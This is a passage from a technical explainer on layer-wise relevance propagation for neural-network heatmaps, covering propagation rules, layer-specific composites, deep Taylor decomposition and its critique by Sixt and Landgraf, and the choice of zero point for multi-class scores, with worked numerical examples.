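A common choice is α = 1, β = 0, which ignores negative contributions. In the small network, the output neuron then passes its relevance of 2 to h₁ and nothing to h₂. Only the input x₁ raises h₁, so x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets 0. As in the contribution propagation of Landecker and colleagues, every neuron divides its relevance in nonnegative fractions, so the heatmap of a positive score has no negative values. But x₂'s relevance of 0 does not show that setting x₂ to zero would triple the score.

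Choosing α = 2, β = 1 brings the negative evidence back, at the price of larger numbers. The output neuron sends 4 and −2 to the hidden neurons, and the inputs end up with 10 and −8. With more layers, the positive and negative relevances can keep growing while their sum stays the same. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, prove a limit on this growth. For a score of 1 and a network of n layers, the positive relevances add up to at most

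2ⁿ⁻¹ · (1 + β)ⁿ

With β = 1, this gives a worst case of 8 for two layers and 524,288 for ten, whereas with β = 0 every relevance lies between 0 and 1 at any network depth. Neither limit depends on the size of the weights, unlike the corresponding limits for gradients.

Some people average heatmaps over altered copies of an image, for example copies with different colours. In the guarantee that Binder and colleagues derive, the number of copies needed for a given precision grows with the square of the range in which relevances can lie.

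An implementation of the alpha-beta rule must also handle neurons without any negative contributions, for which zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻ is zero divided by zero. If it drops that term, the remaining messages add up to αRⱼ, so with α = 2 the neuron passes on twice the relevance it received.

### The gamma rule

The gamma rule favours positive contributions gradually. Samek and colleagues attribute it to Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, an overview of the method. It enlarges the positive weights before it divides the relevance:

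Rᵢ←ⱼ = aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the sum in the divisor includes the bias, treated the same way. With γ = 0 this is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the alpha-beta rule with α = 1, β = 0. In the small network, γ = 1 gives about 3.33 and −1.33, and γ = 10 gives about 2.16 and −0.16. The rule keeps negative evidence, but the size of that evidence depends on the user's choice of γ.

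Binder and colleagues warn that the divisor can still come close to zero if γ is too small to outweigh the negative contributions. With contributions of 2 and −3 and γ = 0.5, it is exactly zero. A hidden ReLU neuron with these contributions would be inactive and have no relevance to pass on, but an output neuron has no ReLU and would return a score of −1.

Some rules misassign relevance when the score is negative, even if the divisor is not zero. For contributions of 2 and −3, the basic rule correctly returns messages of 2 and −3. The gamma rule with γ = 1 returns −4 and 3, so the contribution that supported the class counts against it, and vice versa. The alpha-beta rule with α = 1, β = 0 returns −1 and 0, which assigns all the negative relevance to the contribution that supported the class. Someone explaining why a two-way classifier answered "absent" should therefore avoid these two rules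 in the top layer or explain −f(x), the score for "absent", instead.

For the prediction with a score of 2, the rules give these results:

| Rule | R₁ | R₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 7 | −5 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 2.33 | −1.67 | 0.67 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 3.33 | −1.33 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 10 | −8 | 2 |

Favouring positive contributions can also give relevance to an input that has no influence on the score. Sarpong and Commey mention this possibility. It occurs, for example, with f(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, x₂), where the two x₂ terms always cancel. At x = (1, 1) the score is 1. Under the basic rule, x₂ gets 1 from one hidden neuron and −1 from another, so its relevance is 0. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 drops the negative term at the output neuron, so x₂ gets half the score.

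### Why the basic rule equals gradient times input

In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives exactly the same relevances as gradient times input. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation*, proved this by induction, and Ancona and colleagues also credit a 2016 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues. The proof shows that every neuron below the output has the relevance

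Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ

The output neuron's relevance equals its total, so its message to neuron i in the layer just below is aᵢwᵢ. The weight wᵢ is the derivative of the score with respect to aᵢ.

Now suppose that the equation holds for some layer. A neuron i in the layer below receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ

If neuron j is active, the ReLU leaves its total unchanged, so aⱼ = zⱼ and the two cancel. If it is inactive, it has no relevance to send, and a small change in aᵢ has no effect through it either. What remains is

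Rᵢ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ = aᵢ · ∂f/∂aᵢ

with the sum running over the active neurons. The last step is the chain rule for derivatives. Repeating the argument down to the inputs gives Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

The result holds in the small network. The derivative for x₁ is 3·2 + (−1)·(−1) = 7, and the derivative for x₂ is 3·(−0.5) + (−1)·1 = −2.5. Multiplying them by the inputs 1 and 2 gives 7 and −5. The proof allows biases, as long as each bias keeps its own share of the relevance. For the epsilon rule, the equality holds only if ε is small enough to neglect.

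Ancona and colleagues show that, for other activation functions, the epsilon rule replaces each function's derivative with the ratio g(zⱼ)/zⱼ. For the hyperbolic tangent, this ratio is the function's average slope between 0 and zⱼ. A related method, DeepLIFT, compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input. Ancona and colleagues also prove that the epsilon rule matches DeepLIFT when the reference input is all zeros, the network has no biases, and its activation functions are zero at zero.

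As Bach and colleagues stressed, LRP in general differs from methods based on partial derivatives and doesn't need differentiable activation functions. But applying the basic rule throughout a ReLU network produces a heatmap that ordinary derivatives would also produce, with the same weaknesses. One weakness is noise, because the gradient in a deep network can change abruptly between similar inputs, an effect known as gradient shattering. Samek and colleagues therefore recommend the basic rule only for simple functions, such as the very top layers of an image classifier.

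### Special rules for the first layer

Multiplying by the input means that an input of zero can never get any relevance, as with a black reference image in integrated gradients. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) calls this "an obvious sign of bias". For example, Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 neurons on handwritten digits. The gap at the top of a 4 matters because closing it would turn the digit into a 9. The gradient highlighted this gap, but the basic rule assigned almost no relevance outside the pen strokes.

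They also added random noise to the images. The basic rule's heatmap was very crisp without noise, partly because the background pixels were zero, and it degraded as the noise increased. The heatmap of the gradient alone changed much less.

For this reason, many users switch to a different rule between the first hidden layer and the inputs. For pixels, Samek and colleagues list the zᴮ rule, which takes into account the lowest and highest values, lᵢ and hᵢ, that an input can have:

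Rᵢ←ⱼ = (xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) / Σₖ (xₖwₖⱼ − lₖwₖⱼ⁺ − hₖwₖⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ

If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a black pixel with a weight of −2 has a numerator of 2, because a white pixel in its place would have lowered the neuron's total by 2. A white pixel with the same weight has a numerator of 0.

For inputs without a fixed range, the w² rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. It ignores the value of the input, which can produce the wrong sign. If h₁ in the small network has a relevance of 3, this rule sends about 2.82 to x₁ and 0.18 to x₂, although x₂ lowered h₁. The flat rule divides relevance equally among all the inputs of a neuron and makes the heatmap coarser. (The zᴮ and w² rules come from deep Taylor decomposition.)

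### Convolution, pooling and normalisation

The rules for the small network also apply to most layers in an image classifier. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the layer below, and the neurons at all positions share one set of weights, called a filter. Each neuron still computes a weighted sum, so every rule above applies unchanged. If the patches measure 3 by 3 pixels and the filter moves one pixel at a time, a pixel well inside the image belongs to nine patches and receives nine messages per filter.

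Pooling layers summarise a patch by a single number. Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal weights, so the rules for linear layers cover it. Max-pooling keeps only the largest activation, and Samek and colleagues send all the relevance to the neuron that has it. The proof of Kindermans and colleagues also covers max-pooling, since small changes in the other activations don't affect the result.

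Treating max-pooling as a layer of its own matters for some rules. For positive numbers, a small ReLU network can compute the same maximum:

max(x₁, x₂) = ½ · [max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) + max(0, x₁ + x₂)]

For x = (3, 1), the result is 3. Sending all the relevance to the largest input gives relevances of 3 and 0. On the ReLU version, the basic rule gives the same relevances, but the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 gives 2.5 and 0.5. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different explanations. Sarpong and Commey accordingly claim that LRP is independent of the implementation only for standard rules on particular families of networks.

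A batch-normalisation layer rescales each neuron's total with an average μ and a standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned factor s and shift t. After training, all four numbers are constants, so one can merge the layer with the weighted sum before it:

w′ = s · w / σ, b′ = s · (b − μ) / σ + t

The merged network computes the same scores, and LRP has one fewer layer to handle. Samek and colleagues describe merging as the usual treatment. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* also tried applying the convolutional layers' rule to the batch-normalisation layers instead of merging them.

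Merging the layers before passing relevance back makes no difference to the basic rule, but it does to others. Suppose a neuron receives 3 and −1, the normalisation adds a shift of 2 without rescaling, and the result of 4 has a relevance of 4. With α = 1 and β = 0, the positive input gets 2 if the layers are separate and 2.4 if they are merged. The results differ because, with separate layers, the −1 reduces the total to 2 before relevance is divided between that total and the shift.

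Local renormalisation, found in some older image classifiers, is harder to handle because it divides a neuron's activation by a quantity that depends on the activations of neighbouring neurons, so the result is no longer a weighted sum. Bach and colleagues suggested approximating such a layer with a Taylor expansion. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) extends LRP to these layers and evaluates the extension on three collections of images.

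### Different rules at different depths

Because each layer needs only the relevances from the layer above, nothing prevents a user from changing the rule along the way. Such a combination is called a composite. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the 2019 overview, made the choice of a rule for each layer one of its main topics, and most applications to image classifiers now follow a similar pattern:

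| Part of the network | Typical rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Top layers | Basic or epsilon | Keeps positive and negative evidence about the class apart |
| Convolutional layers | Gamma, or alpha-beta with α = 1, β = 0 | Reduces noise |
| First layer | zᴮ, w² or flat | Lets inputs of zero receive relevance |

Samek and colleagues justify the middle row by pointing out that a stack of convolutional layers is strongly nonlinear, which makes it hard to determine the positive or negative effect of each pixel. It is more practical to assign relevance to a group of pixels, and giving positive contributions more weight does this.

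In the small network, a composite can use the basic rule in the top layer, which gives h₁ a relevance of 3 and h₂ a relevance of −1. In the lower layer, α = 1, β = 0 passes relevance only to the inputs that raise each neuron, so x₁ gets the 3 from h₁ and x₂ gets the −1 from h₂. The result, (3, −1), shows that x₂ activates a neuron that counts against the class, which is lost in the (2, 0) from using α = 1, β = 0 throughout. It doesn't show that x₂ also lowers h₁.

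*Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019) illustrates the problem with using a single rule in every layer of VGG-16. It compares the heatmaps for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" on one photograph. With either the basic rule or the alpha-beta rule, the heatmaps for the two classes were nearly or exactly the same, so they could not show why the network scored one class higher than the other. The heatmaps from the basic rule also showed the effect of gradient shattering.

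Other studies use similar composites. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which looks for classifiers that rely on accidental features of their training data, uses the epsilon rule near the output, the gamma rule in the middle and the zᴮ rule near the input. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) assigns the rules by type of layer: epsilon to fully connected layers, where each neuron takes input from the whole layer below, zᴮ to the first convolutional layer and gamma to the other convolutional layers. It varies γ from 0 to 0.25 and tests the limit of infinite γ. Larger values were better at placing relevance on the correct part of the image.

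The drawback of composites is that they add choices that neither conservation nor the trained network determines. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* considers this the main problem with the modified rules, because users have to adjust ε, γ, α and β, or mix rules, for each dataset. The usual pattern is used largely for practical reasons. Researchers found that it produced cleaner heatmaps, and Sarpong and Commey report that composites have matched the behaviour of models better than single rules in experiments. Reproducing a heatmap therefore requires knowing the rule for each layer, the parameter values and whether the normalisation layers were merged.

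### Computing cost and software

Computing an LRP explanation takes about as much computation as the backward pass that yields the gradient. Samek and colleagues state that a graphics processor can produce hundreds of explanations per second. VGG-16 needs about 15.5 billion elementary operations to classify an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Removing each pixel in turn and recording the change in the score would require repeating this computation 50,176 times. Ancona and colleagues mention a method of this kind that can take hours for a single image.

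The low cost comes from handling a whole layer at once instead of sending messages one by one. For the epsilon rule, *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* gives a formula that amounts to four steps:

1. Compute the totals zⱼ, and add the stabiliser to each.
2. Divide each relevance Rⱼ by the result.
3. Pass these quotients back through the weights, which gives every neuron i below the sum of wᵢⱼ times the quotient of j.
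4. Multiply each sum by the activation aᵢ.

In the small network without a stabiliser, the first layer has totals (1, 1) and relevances (3, −1), so the quotients are also 3 and −1. Passing them back gives 7 and −2.5, and multiplying by the inputs gives 7 and −5. Step 3 is the same operation that computes gradients, so standard software can perform it.

Ancona and colleagues offer an even shorter implementation. They replace the derivative of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input, which takes only a few lines of code, then run the ordinary gradient computation and multiply the result by the input.

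Users rarely need to write these steps themselves. TU Berlin (2019) hosts a tutorial to accompany the 2019 overview, with code for VGG-16 and a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Zennit, a library for the machine-learning framework PyTorch, contains ready-made composites such as EpsilonPlusFlat, which applies the epsilon rule to fully connected layers, the "plus" rule (α = 1, β = 0) to convolutional layers and the flat rule to the first layer. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes a package for the statistical language R that also lets users set the rule for each layer.

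These tools must recognise a network's layer types before they can apply the rules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which aims to work with any kind of model. The paper derives the epsilon rule for a linear layer using zero as the reference point for every neuron's inputs.

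## Do the propagation rules in fact measure from maximal uncertainty?

None of the propagation rules includes a search for an input on which the classifier is undecided. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that LRP, unlike the Taylor-type decomposition, "does not require to use a second point besides the input point". Yet they justified measuring from zero by a comparison with such points.

Any rule that conserves relevance measures the total from the decision boundary, even a rule that assigns the whole score to the first pixel. But Bach and colleagues wanted to know which inputs moved the classifier away from indecision, and that depends on each input's share of the total. A rule would meet their aim if dividing relevance its way were equivalent to a comparison with an input on which the classifier is undecided, even though nobody computes such an input.

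### One Taylor expansion per neuron

Montavon and colleagues connected the rules to root points with deep Taylor decomposition, which they posted in 2015 and published in a journal in 2017. They considered the choice among the original LRP rules mainly heuristic and wanted to derive it from Taylor expansions. They expanded the relevance of each neuron separately instead of expanding the whole network once.

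The relevance Rⱼ of a neuron would have been different if the activations below it had been different, so one can treat it as a function of those activations, a = (a₁, a₂, …). A root point ã of this function is a set of activations for which Rⱼ is zero. The first-order expansion around it is

Rⱼ(a) ≈ Σᵢ (aᵢ − ãᵢ) · ∂Rⱼ/∂aᵢ(ã)

and the i-th term becomes the message from neuron j to neuron i.

The simplest case is a network with one layer of ReLU neurons whose activations add up to the score. At the top, the only nonnegative activations that add up to zero are all zero, so Montavon and colleagues use those as the root. The slope there is 1 for every neuron, which makes each neuron's relevance equal to its activation:

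Rⱼ(a) = max(0, bⱼ + Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ)

While the neuron is active, the slopes of this function are the weights. To find a root, start at a and move in a straight line, in some direction v, until the neuron's total zⱼ has fallen to zero. This happens at

ã = a − (zⱼ / Σₖ vₖwₖⱼ) · v

and inserting this point into the expansion gives the messages

Rᵢ←ⱼ = vᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σₖ vₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

The direction v therefore determines the propagation rule. The root point no longer appears in the formula, so a rule can have one without anyone having to search for it.

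### The roots of a single neuron

The first hidden neuron of the small network, h₁, has inputs (1, 2), weights (2, −0.5) and no bias. Its total is 2 − 1 = 1, so its activation is 1, and we can let its relevance be 1 as well. Its roots are all the points with 2ã₁ = 0.5ã₂. Different directions lead to different roots:

| Direction from (1, 2) | Root point | Messages | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the origin | (0, 0) | 2, −1 | Basic |
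| Shortest way to a root | (0.53, 2.12) | 0.94, 0.06 | w² |
| Lowering only the input with a positive weight | (0.5, 2) | 1, 0 | Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 |
| Towards the origin, but twice as fast for the positive weight | (0.33, 1.33) | 1.33, −0.33 | Gamma, γ = 1 |
| Towards the least favourable input, (0, 3) | (0.6, 2.4) | 0.8, 0.2 | zᴮ, for inputs from 0 to 3 |

Each message is an input's value in x minus its value at the reference point, multiplied by its weight. At the root (0.5, 2), the second input has the same value as in x, so its message is 0. At the origin it is 2 lower, and since its weight is −0.5, its message is −1. At the nearest root it is slightly higher than in x, so the w² rule gives it the wrong sign, crediting it for being lower in x than at the root.

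Montavon and colleagues choose among these roots by checking which are possible inputs. If no input value can exceed 2, the nearest root (0.53, 2.12) is not a possible input, so the w² rule is unsuitable. They recommend the rule with α = 1, β = 0 for activations that cannot be negative, and the zᴮ rule for pixels with a fixed range. Both rules also meet their requirement that heatmaps have no negative values.

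Requiring the root to be a possible input still leaves most of the choice open. For this neuron, any two messages R₁ and R₂ that add up to 1 have a root, at (1 − R₁/2, 2 + 2R₂). Excluding negative activations rules out only the divisions that give the first input more than 2. So there is a choice of root at every neuron, as there is for the whole score of a linear classifier.

The epsilon rule expands around a point that isn't a root. With ε = 1, the messages are 1 and −0.5, which correspond to an expansion around (0.5, 1). The neuron's activation there is still 0.5, which is the half of the relevance that the stabiliser absorbs.

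### A silent neuron is not an undecided classifier

At every root in the table, h₁ has an activation of zero, but the classifier isn't necessarily undecided there. The small network's score is 3h₁ − h₂, with h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂). At the root (0.5, 2), h₂ is 1.5, so the score is −1.5 and the answer is "absent". Conversely, the score is zero at the input (1, 2.8), where h₁ has an activation of 0.6.

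Each neuron also has its own root. For h₂, the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 gives the root (1, 1), where the network's score is 4.5. The messages from h₁ thus compare x with an input that the network classifies as "absent", and those from h₂ compare it with an input that scores even higher than x. A pixel's relevance is the sum of the messages from both neurons, so it is not measured from a single starting point.

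The output neuron is an exception, because its value is the score. When the score is zero, a two-way classifier with its threshold at zero is undecided, so the top-layer messages do refer to an undecided state of the hidden neurons. But Montavon and colleagues take zero to mean that the object is absent. A classifier should confidently answer "no building" when given their example of a good root point, the photograph with the blurred building.

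### Constant factors and negative biases

In a deeper network, a neuron's relevance depends on the layers above as well as on its activation. Montavon and colleagues deal with this through a relevance model, a simplified formula for the relevance as a function of the activations below. In simplified notation, it is

Rⱼ = aⱼ · cⱼ

where cⱼ combines the influence of everything above the neuron. They argue that cⱼ depends only weakly on the activations below and treat it as constant. It then cancels out of the message formula, so the rules for one layer apply to every layer.

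The small network shows the effect of assuming a constant factor. If the output neuron uses the basic rule, h₁ has a relevance of 3h₁, so the factor is constant, as assumed. With α = 1 and β = 0, h₁ gets the whole score, 3h₁ − h₂, because it is the only neuron with a positive contribution. At x this equals 2, so the factor is 2. As x₁ decreases with x₂ kept at 2, the exact relevance of h₁ reaches zero at x₁ ≈ 0.71, where the network is undecided and h₁ is still 0.43. With the factor fixed at 2, the relevance reaches zero only at x₁ = 0.5, where h₁ itself is zero, so in this example the assumption replaces an undecided input with one that deactivates a neuron.

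Montavon and colleagues also tried a relevance model without fixed factors, a small additional network trained to predict each neuron's relevance. They compared it with the constant model on pairs of handwritten digits, using a classifier with two layers of 400 ReLU neurons, and the two gave heatmaps of similar quality. Fixing the factors therefore did little visible harm on this task, though the two models may still have different roots. For the large image classifiers CaffeNet and GoogleNet, they used only the constant model.

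The derivation also requires that no bias is positive. With a bias of −0.5, the activation of h₁ is 0.5 at (1, 2) and reaches zero at (0.5, 1) on the line to the origin. The messages are then 1 and −0.5, which add up to the activation. With a bias of 1, the activation is 2, and h₁ is still active at the origin. The root on the same line is then (−1, −2), which is impossible because activations from a ReLU layer can't be negative.

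Montavon and colleagues kept the biases in their own digit networks at or below zero throughout training. They note that their framework does not allow positive biases, but CaffeNet and GoogleNet had them, so Montavon and colleagues treated those biases as extra neurons that can receive relevance. The paper that proposed the theory therefore already adjusted it to produce heatmaps of real photographs.

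Software packages also handle biases differently. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* compares two of them on a neuron with one input of 1, a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.25, whose output is 0.75. With α = 1 and β = 0, innsight returns a relevance of 0.75 and innvestigate returns 1. The neuron's output reaches zero when its input is 0.25, which is the deep Taylor root. The innsight result matches the distance from that root to the actual input, while the innvestigate result matches the distance from an input of zero.

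*Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) describes deep Taylor decomposition as choosing a reference point at which to take the slopes and a way to divide the bias among the inputs. It counts everything except slope times input as bias, including the function's value at the reference point, so in this form the reference point need not be a root.

### When the zero input is the reference

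All the neurons do share a starting point in a ReLU network without biases. An input of all zeros gives every neuron an activation of zero, which is the root that the basic rule uses for each neuron. The separate comparisons therefore add up to a comparison between x and the zero input, whose score is f(0) = 0.

Nothing is left over, because multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number t multiplies its score by t as well:

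f(tx) = t · f(x)

Taking the derivative of both sides with respect to t, at t = 1, gives

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x)

The left side is the sum of gradient times input.

Here LRP compares x with an input that is undecided because it is blank. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) proves a result similar to the equality with gradient times input, for scores that measure how alike two inputs are. Under the basic rule, each pair of features, one from each input, receives the product of their values multiplied by a second derivative.

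Biases break the connection. If h₁ has a bias of 1, the score is 5 for x and 3 for the zero input. The inputs' total relevance of 2 is the difference between the two scores, so it measures the change from one "present" prediction to a more confident one. With a bias of −0.5, the score is 0.5 for x and 0 for the zero input, but the total is still 2, which matches neither the score nor the difference. This is because h₁ becomes inactive halfway from x to the origin, and the slopes at x no longer apply beyond that point.

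*Not Just a Black Box* (2016), by Shrikumar and colleagues, also deals with networks that end in a sigmoid function. The paper starts from the total that enters the sigmoid instead of the output. The sigmoid turns a total of zero into an output of 0.5, so for a two-way classifier the zero point is at a probability of 0.5, as Bach and colleagues intended.

### The objections of Sixt and Landgraf

Some users of LRP have treated deep Taylor decomposition as a reason to trust its heatmaps. A 2022 overview by Holzinger and colleagues lists "its theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method" among the method's main advantages. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022), Sixt and Landgraf concluded that the theory does not support such claims.

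Sixt and Landgraf first question whether the roots are valid points for an expansion. A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions, and the score is a linear function within each one. A first-order expansion is exact if the root lies in the same region as the input x. If the root lies in another region, the slopes there may be completely different, and nothing limits the error. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so the region around x may be small. Montavon and colleagues hoped that expanding one layer at a time would make suitable roots easier to find, but Sixt and Landgraf prove that this cannot enlarge the area in which roots are valid.

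They tested this on a network with three layers of ten ReLU neurons, random weights and no positive biases. For 1,000 random inputs, they computed the roots that four rules imply: the basic rule, the gamma rule with γ = 1, the w² rule, and the rule with α = 1 and β = 0. If a root lies in the same region as the input, the network's gradient must be the same at both. Every rule failed this check for some inputs. Some roots produced the same output as the input, so the difference between root and input could not explain the output.

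The network was untrained, but Sixt and Landgraf point out that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. This one does not show how often the roots fail in trained classifiers. Sixt and Landgraf expect the problem to be worse in larger networks because these have more regions.

Sixt and Landgraf also reject the argument that negative biases guarantee a root at the origin. A neuron with a negative bias is zero there, but its slopes are also zero, so an expansion around the origin would give every input a relevance of zero. The criticism is correct, but it weakens the stated guarantee more than the rules. For a single neuron, Montavon and colleagues use the first root on the way to the origin, such as (0.5, 1) in the example with a bias of −0.5. The neuron's output has just reached zero at that point, and the slopes on its active side are the weights.

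A more serious objection concerns how a root changes with the input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that if the root stays fixed for all inputs in a region, the whole procedure reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between x and the root. Montavon and colleagues wanted something more stable than the gradient, but fixed roots would give them the gradient again.

The way the roots move with the input controls what the lower layers receive. For the neuron h₁, fixing the root at the origin makes the message to the second input −0.5x₂, which depends on x₂ alone. With the nearest root, which moves when x moves, the message is about 0.06 · (2x₁ − 0.5x₂), which depends mostly on x₁. In a deeper network, the next step down would expand these messages in turn, and their slopes would differ. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify any explanation, because it barely restricts how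 the roots move.

In practice, users fix the rules in advance and apply them to every image instead of inventing new roots for each one, so they cannot produce arbitrary heatmaps. But a theory that would support a different rule equally well gives no reason to prefer the one in use. Sixt and Landgraf contrast this with Shapley values, which are the only values that satisfy a particular set of four axioms.

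### Heatmaps that ignore the answer

The critique grew out of an earlier experimental finding. In *When Explanations Lie* (2020), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf tested several methods that pass modified relevances backward, including LRP and deep Taylor decomposition. Except for DeepLIFT's, the explanations did not depend on the parameters of the later layers.

Repeated averaging explains how this can happen when a rule allows only positive fractions. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60 percent of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40 percent to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left neuron, the split is 60 to 40 after one layer and 50.4 to 49.6 after three. If it all starts on the right, the split after three layers is 49.6 to 50.4. After a few more layers, the starting point makes almost no difference. The output class determines where the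 relevance starts, so the heatmaps for different classes become nearly identical.

Such a heatmap cannot show what moved the classifier away from indecision about one particular class. Yet *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* found that the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 highlighted the right objects in its question-answering task. The paper suggested that the problem might dominate only in very deep networks.

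Sixt and Landgraf repeated the setup with a network that answered 93.47 percent of the questions correctly. They compared 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same type, such as another shape, and found no visible difference. Asking a different question about the same picture did change the heatmap. The network combines the question with the image features before its last layers, so the question affects activations that the rule uses. The heatmap can therefore mark the right object without depending on the answer it is supposed to explain.

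Composites are a partial remedy. Sixt and Landgraf accept that heatmaps depend on the class when the basic rule is used in the fully connected layers and α = 1, β = 0 in the convolutional layers, but they add that the convolutional part still produces a fixed pattern, which the upper layers can only strengthen or weaken in patches. If the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions, the class can affect the heatmap only through that grid. The theory of root points did not predict which combination would work.

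### Theoretical work since the critique

Deep Taylor decomposition is still the usual justification for new rules. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) presents it as the basis of rules for two operations in language models. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) describes the rules as local expansions around a reference point. Neither description requires the function to be zero at that point. An expansion around an arbitrary reference point is still mathematically valid, but it no longer connects the messages to a point of maximal uncertainty.

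*Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) makes its assumptions more explicit. It applies LRP to classifiers that compare an input with stored training examples, including support vector machines. The relevance to be divided is a product of three factors that all depend on the input. The paper treats two of them as locally constant, which leaves a linear function to expand. According to the paper, this approximation is especially accurate when a single pair of stored examples dominates. The user then chooses where the reference points lie on given line segments by setting a parameter η between 0 and 1.

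This work makes it easier to see what a rule assumes, but it doesn't remove the freedom that Sixt and Landgraf criticised. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* calls LRP an "implicit-baseline" method, which is fair. Each rule implies a comparison with some baseline, but a reader of the heatmap usually doesn't see which one.

### What "relative to maximal uncertainty" can mean

The total relevance of a two-way classifier with its threshold at zero is measured from the point of maximal uncertainty, as long as the rules conserve relevance and the sum includes the part that goes to the biases. This concerns only where the zero of the scale lies.

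The basic rule measures individual shares from maximal uncertainty in a ReLU network without biases, where the undecided input is the blank one. For the other rules, deep Taylor decomposition supports a weaker claim, that each neuron's messages measure how its inputs differ from a root, a state in which its output would be zero. Even this claim depends on the choice of roots, which the theory doesn't determine, and on factors that may not be constant.

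In the small network, the undecided input (1, 2.8) differs from x = (1, 2) only in x₂. Lowering x₂ from 2.8 to 2 raises the score from 0 to 2, so relative to this undecided input, x₂ accounts for the entire score. Yet none of the rules applied earlier gives x₂ a positive relevance, and the basic rule gives it −5. Someone who wants to know what separates an input from a particular undecided one has to choose the undecided input and compare the two directly.

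## Where is the zero point when there are several classes, or none?

With a single score and a threshold at zero, a score of zero means that the classifier is undecided. A network that chooses among several classes has a score for each of them and returns the class with the highest score. Most such networks turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. For a class t it is

pₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

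where zₜ is the score of class t and the sum runs over all classes. Adding 5 to every score multiplies the numerator and the divisor by the same number, so the probabilities stay the same. The scores (0, −5) and (5, 0) both give the first class a probability of about 0.993. In the first case the near-certain winner has a score of zero, and in the second the loser does.

LRP nevertheless usually starts from one class score, so it explains that class "in isolation from other classes" (*What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, 2016).

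### Why a single class score has no fixed zero

Suppose the last hidden layer has the activations (1, 1), class A has the weights (2, 1) and class B has the weights (1, 2). Both scores are 3, so the classifier is undecided. Now add the same weights, (−3, 1), to both classes:

| What is decomposed | Original weights | After adding (−3, 1) to both classes |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | (2, 1), sum 3 | (−1, 2), sum 1 |
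| Score of B | (1, 2), sum 3 | (−2, 3), sum 1 |
| Score of A minus score of B | (1, −1), sum 0 | (1, −1), sum 0 |

The addition changes both scores by the same amount for every input, so the two networks always return the same probabilities. But the first activation is the main evidence for A in the first network and counts against A in the second. Only the last row is the same in both networks. It adds up to zero, as it should for an undecided classifier, and shows that one activation supports A while the other counts against it.

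Training on the probabilities alone gives no reason to prefer one of these networks. Many training procedures also penalise large squared weights, which favours the network whose weights for each activation average to zero across the classes. In that network, a score measures how far a class is above the average class. Zero is then well defined, but it does not mark a point where the classifier is undecided.

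Explaining the probability instead of the score brings in the other classes, at a price. For two classes, *Deep Relevance Regularization* (2019), which deals with tumour classification, gives the gradient of the probability as

∇p₁ = p₁(1 − p₁) · (∇z₁ − ∇z₂)

The factor p₁(1 − p₁) is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so relevances based on this gradient nearly vanish when the network is confident. The paper therefore advises using scores. But the factor is the same for every input, so it cancels when a heatmap is scaled to its largest value. The scaled heatmap still reflects the difference between the two score gradients, which a single score does not capture. Explaining z₁ − z₂ keeps this comparison between the classes without shrinking the relevances.

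### What counts as undecided

With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 are the only undecided state. With three, "undecided" could mean that two classes tie for first place, that one class is exactly as likely as the others together, or that all three are equally likely. For the probabilities (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) of classes A, B and C, these readings give different totals:

| Undecided state | Quantity that is zero there | Value |
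|---|---|---|
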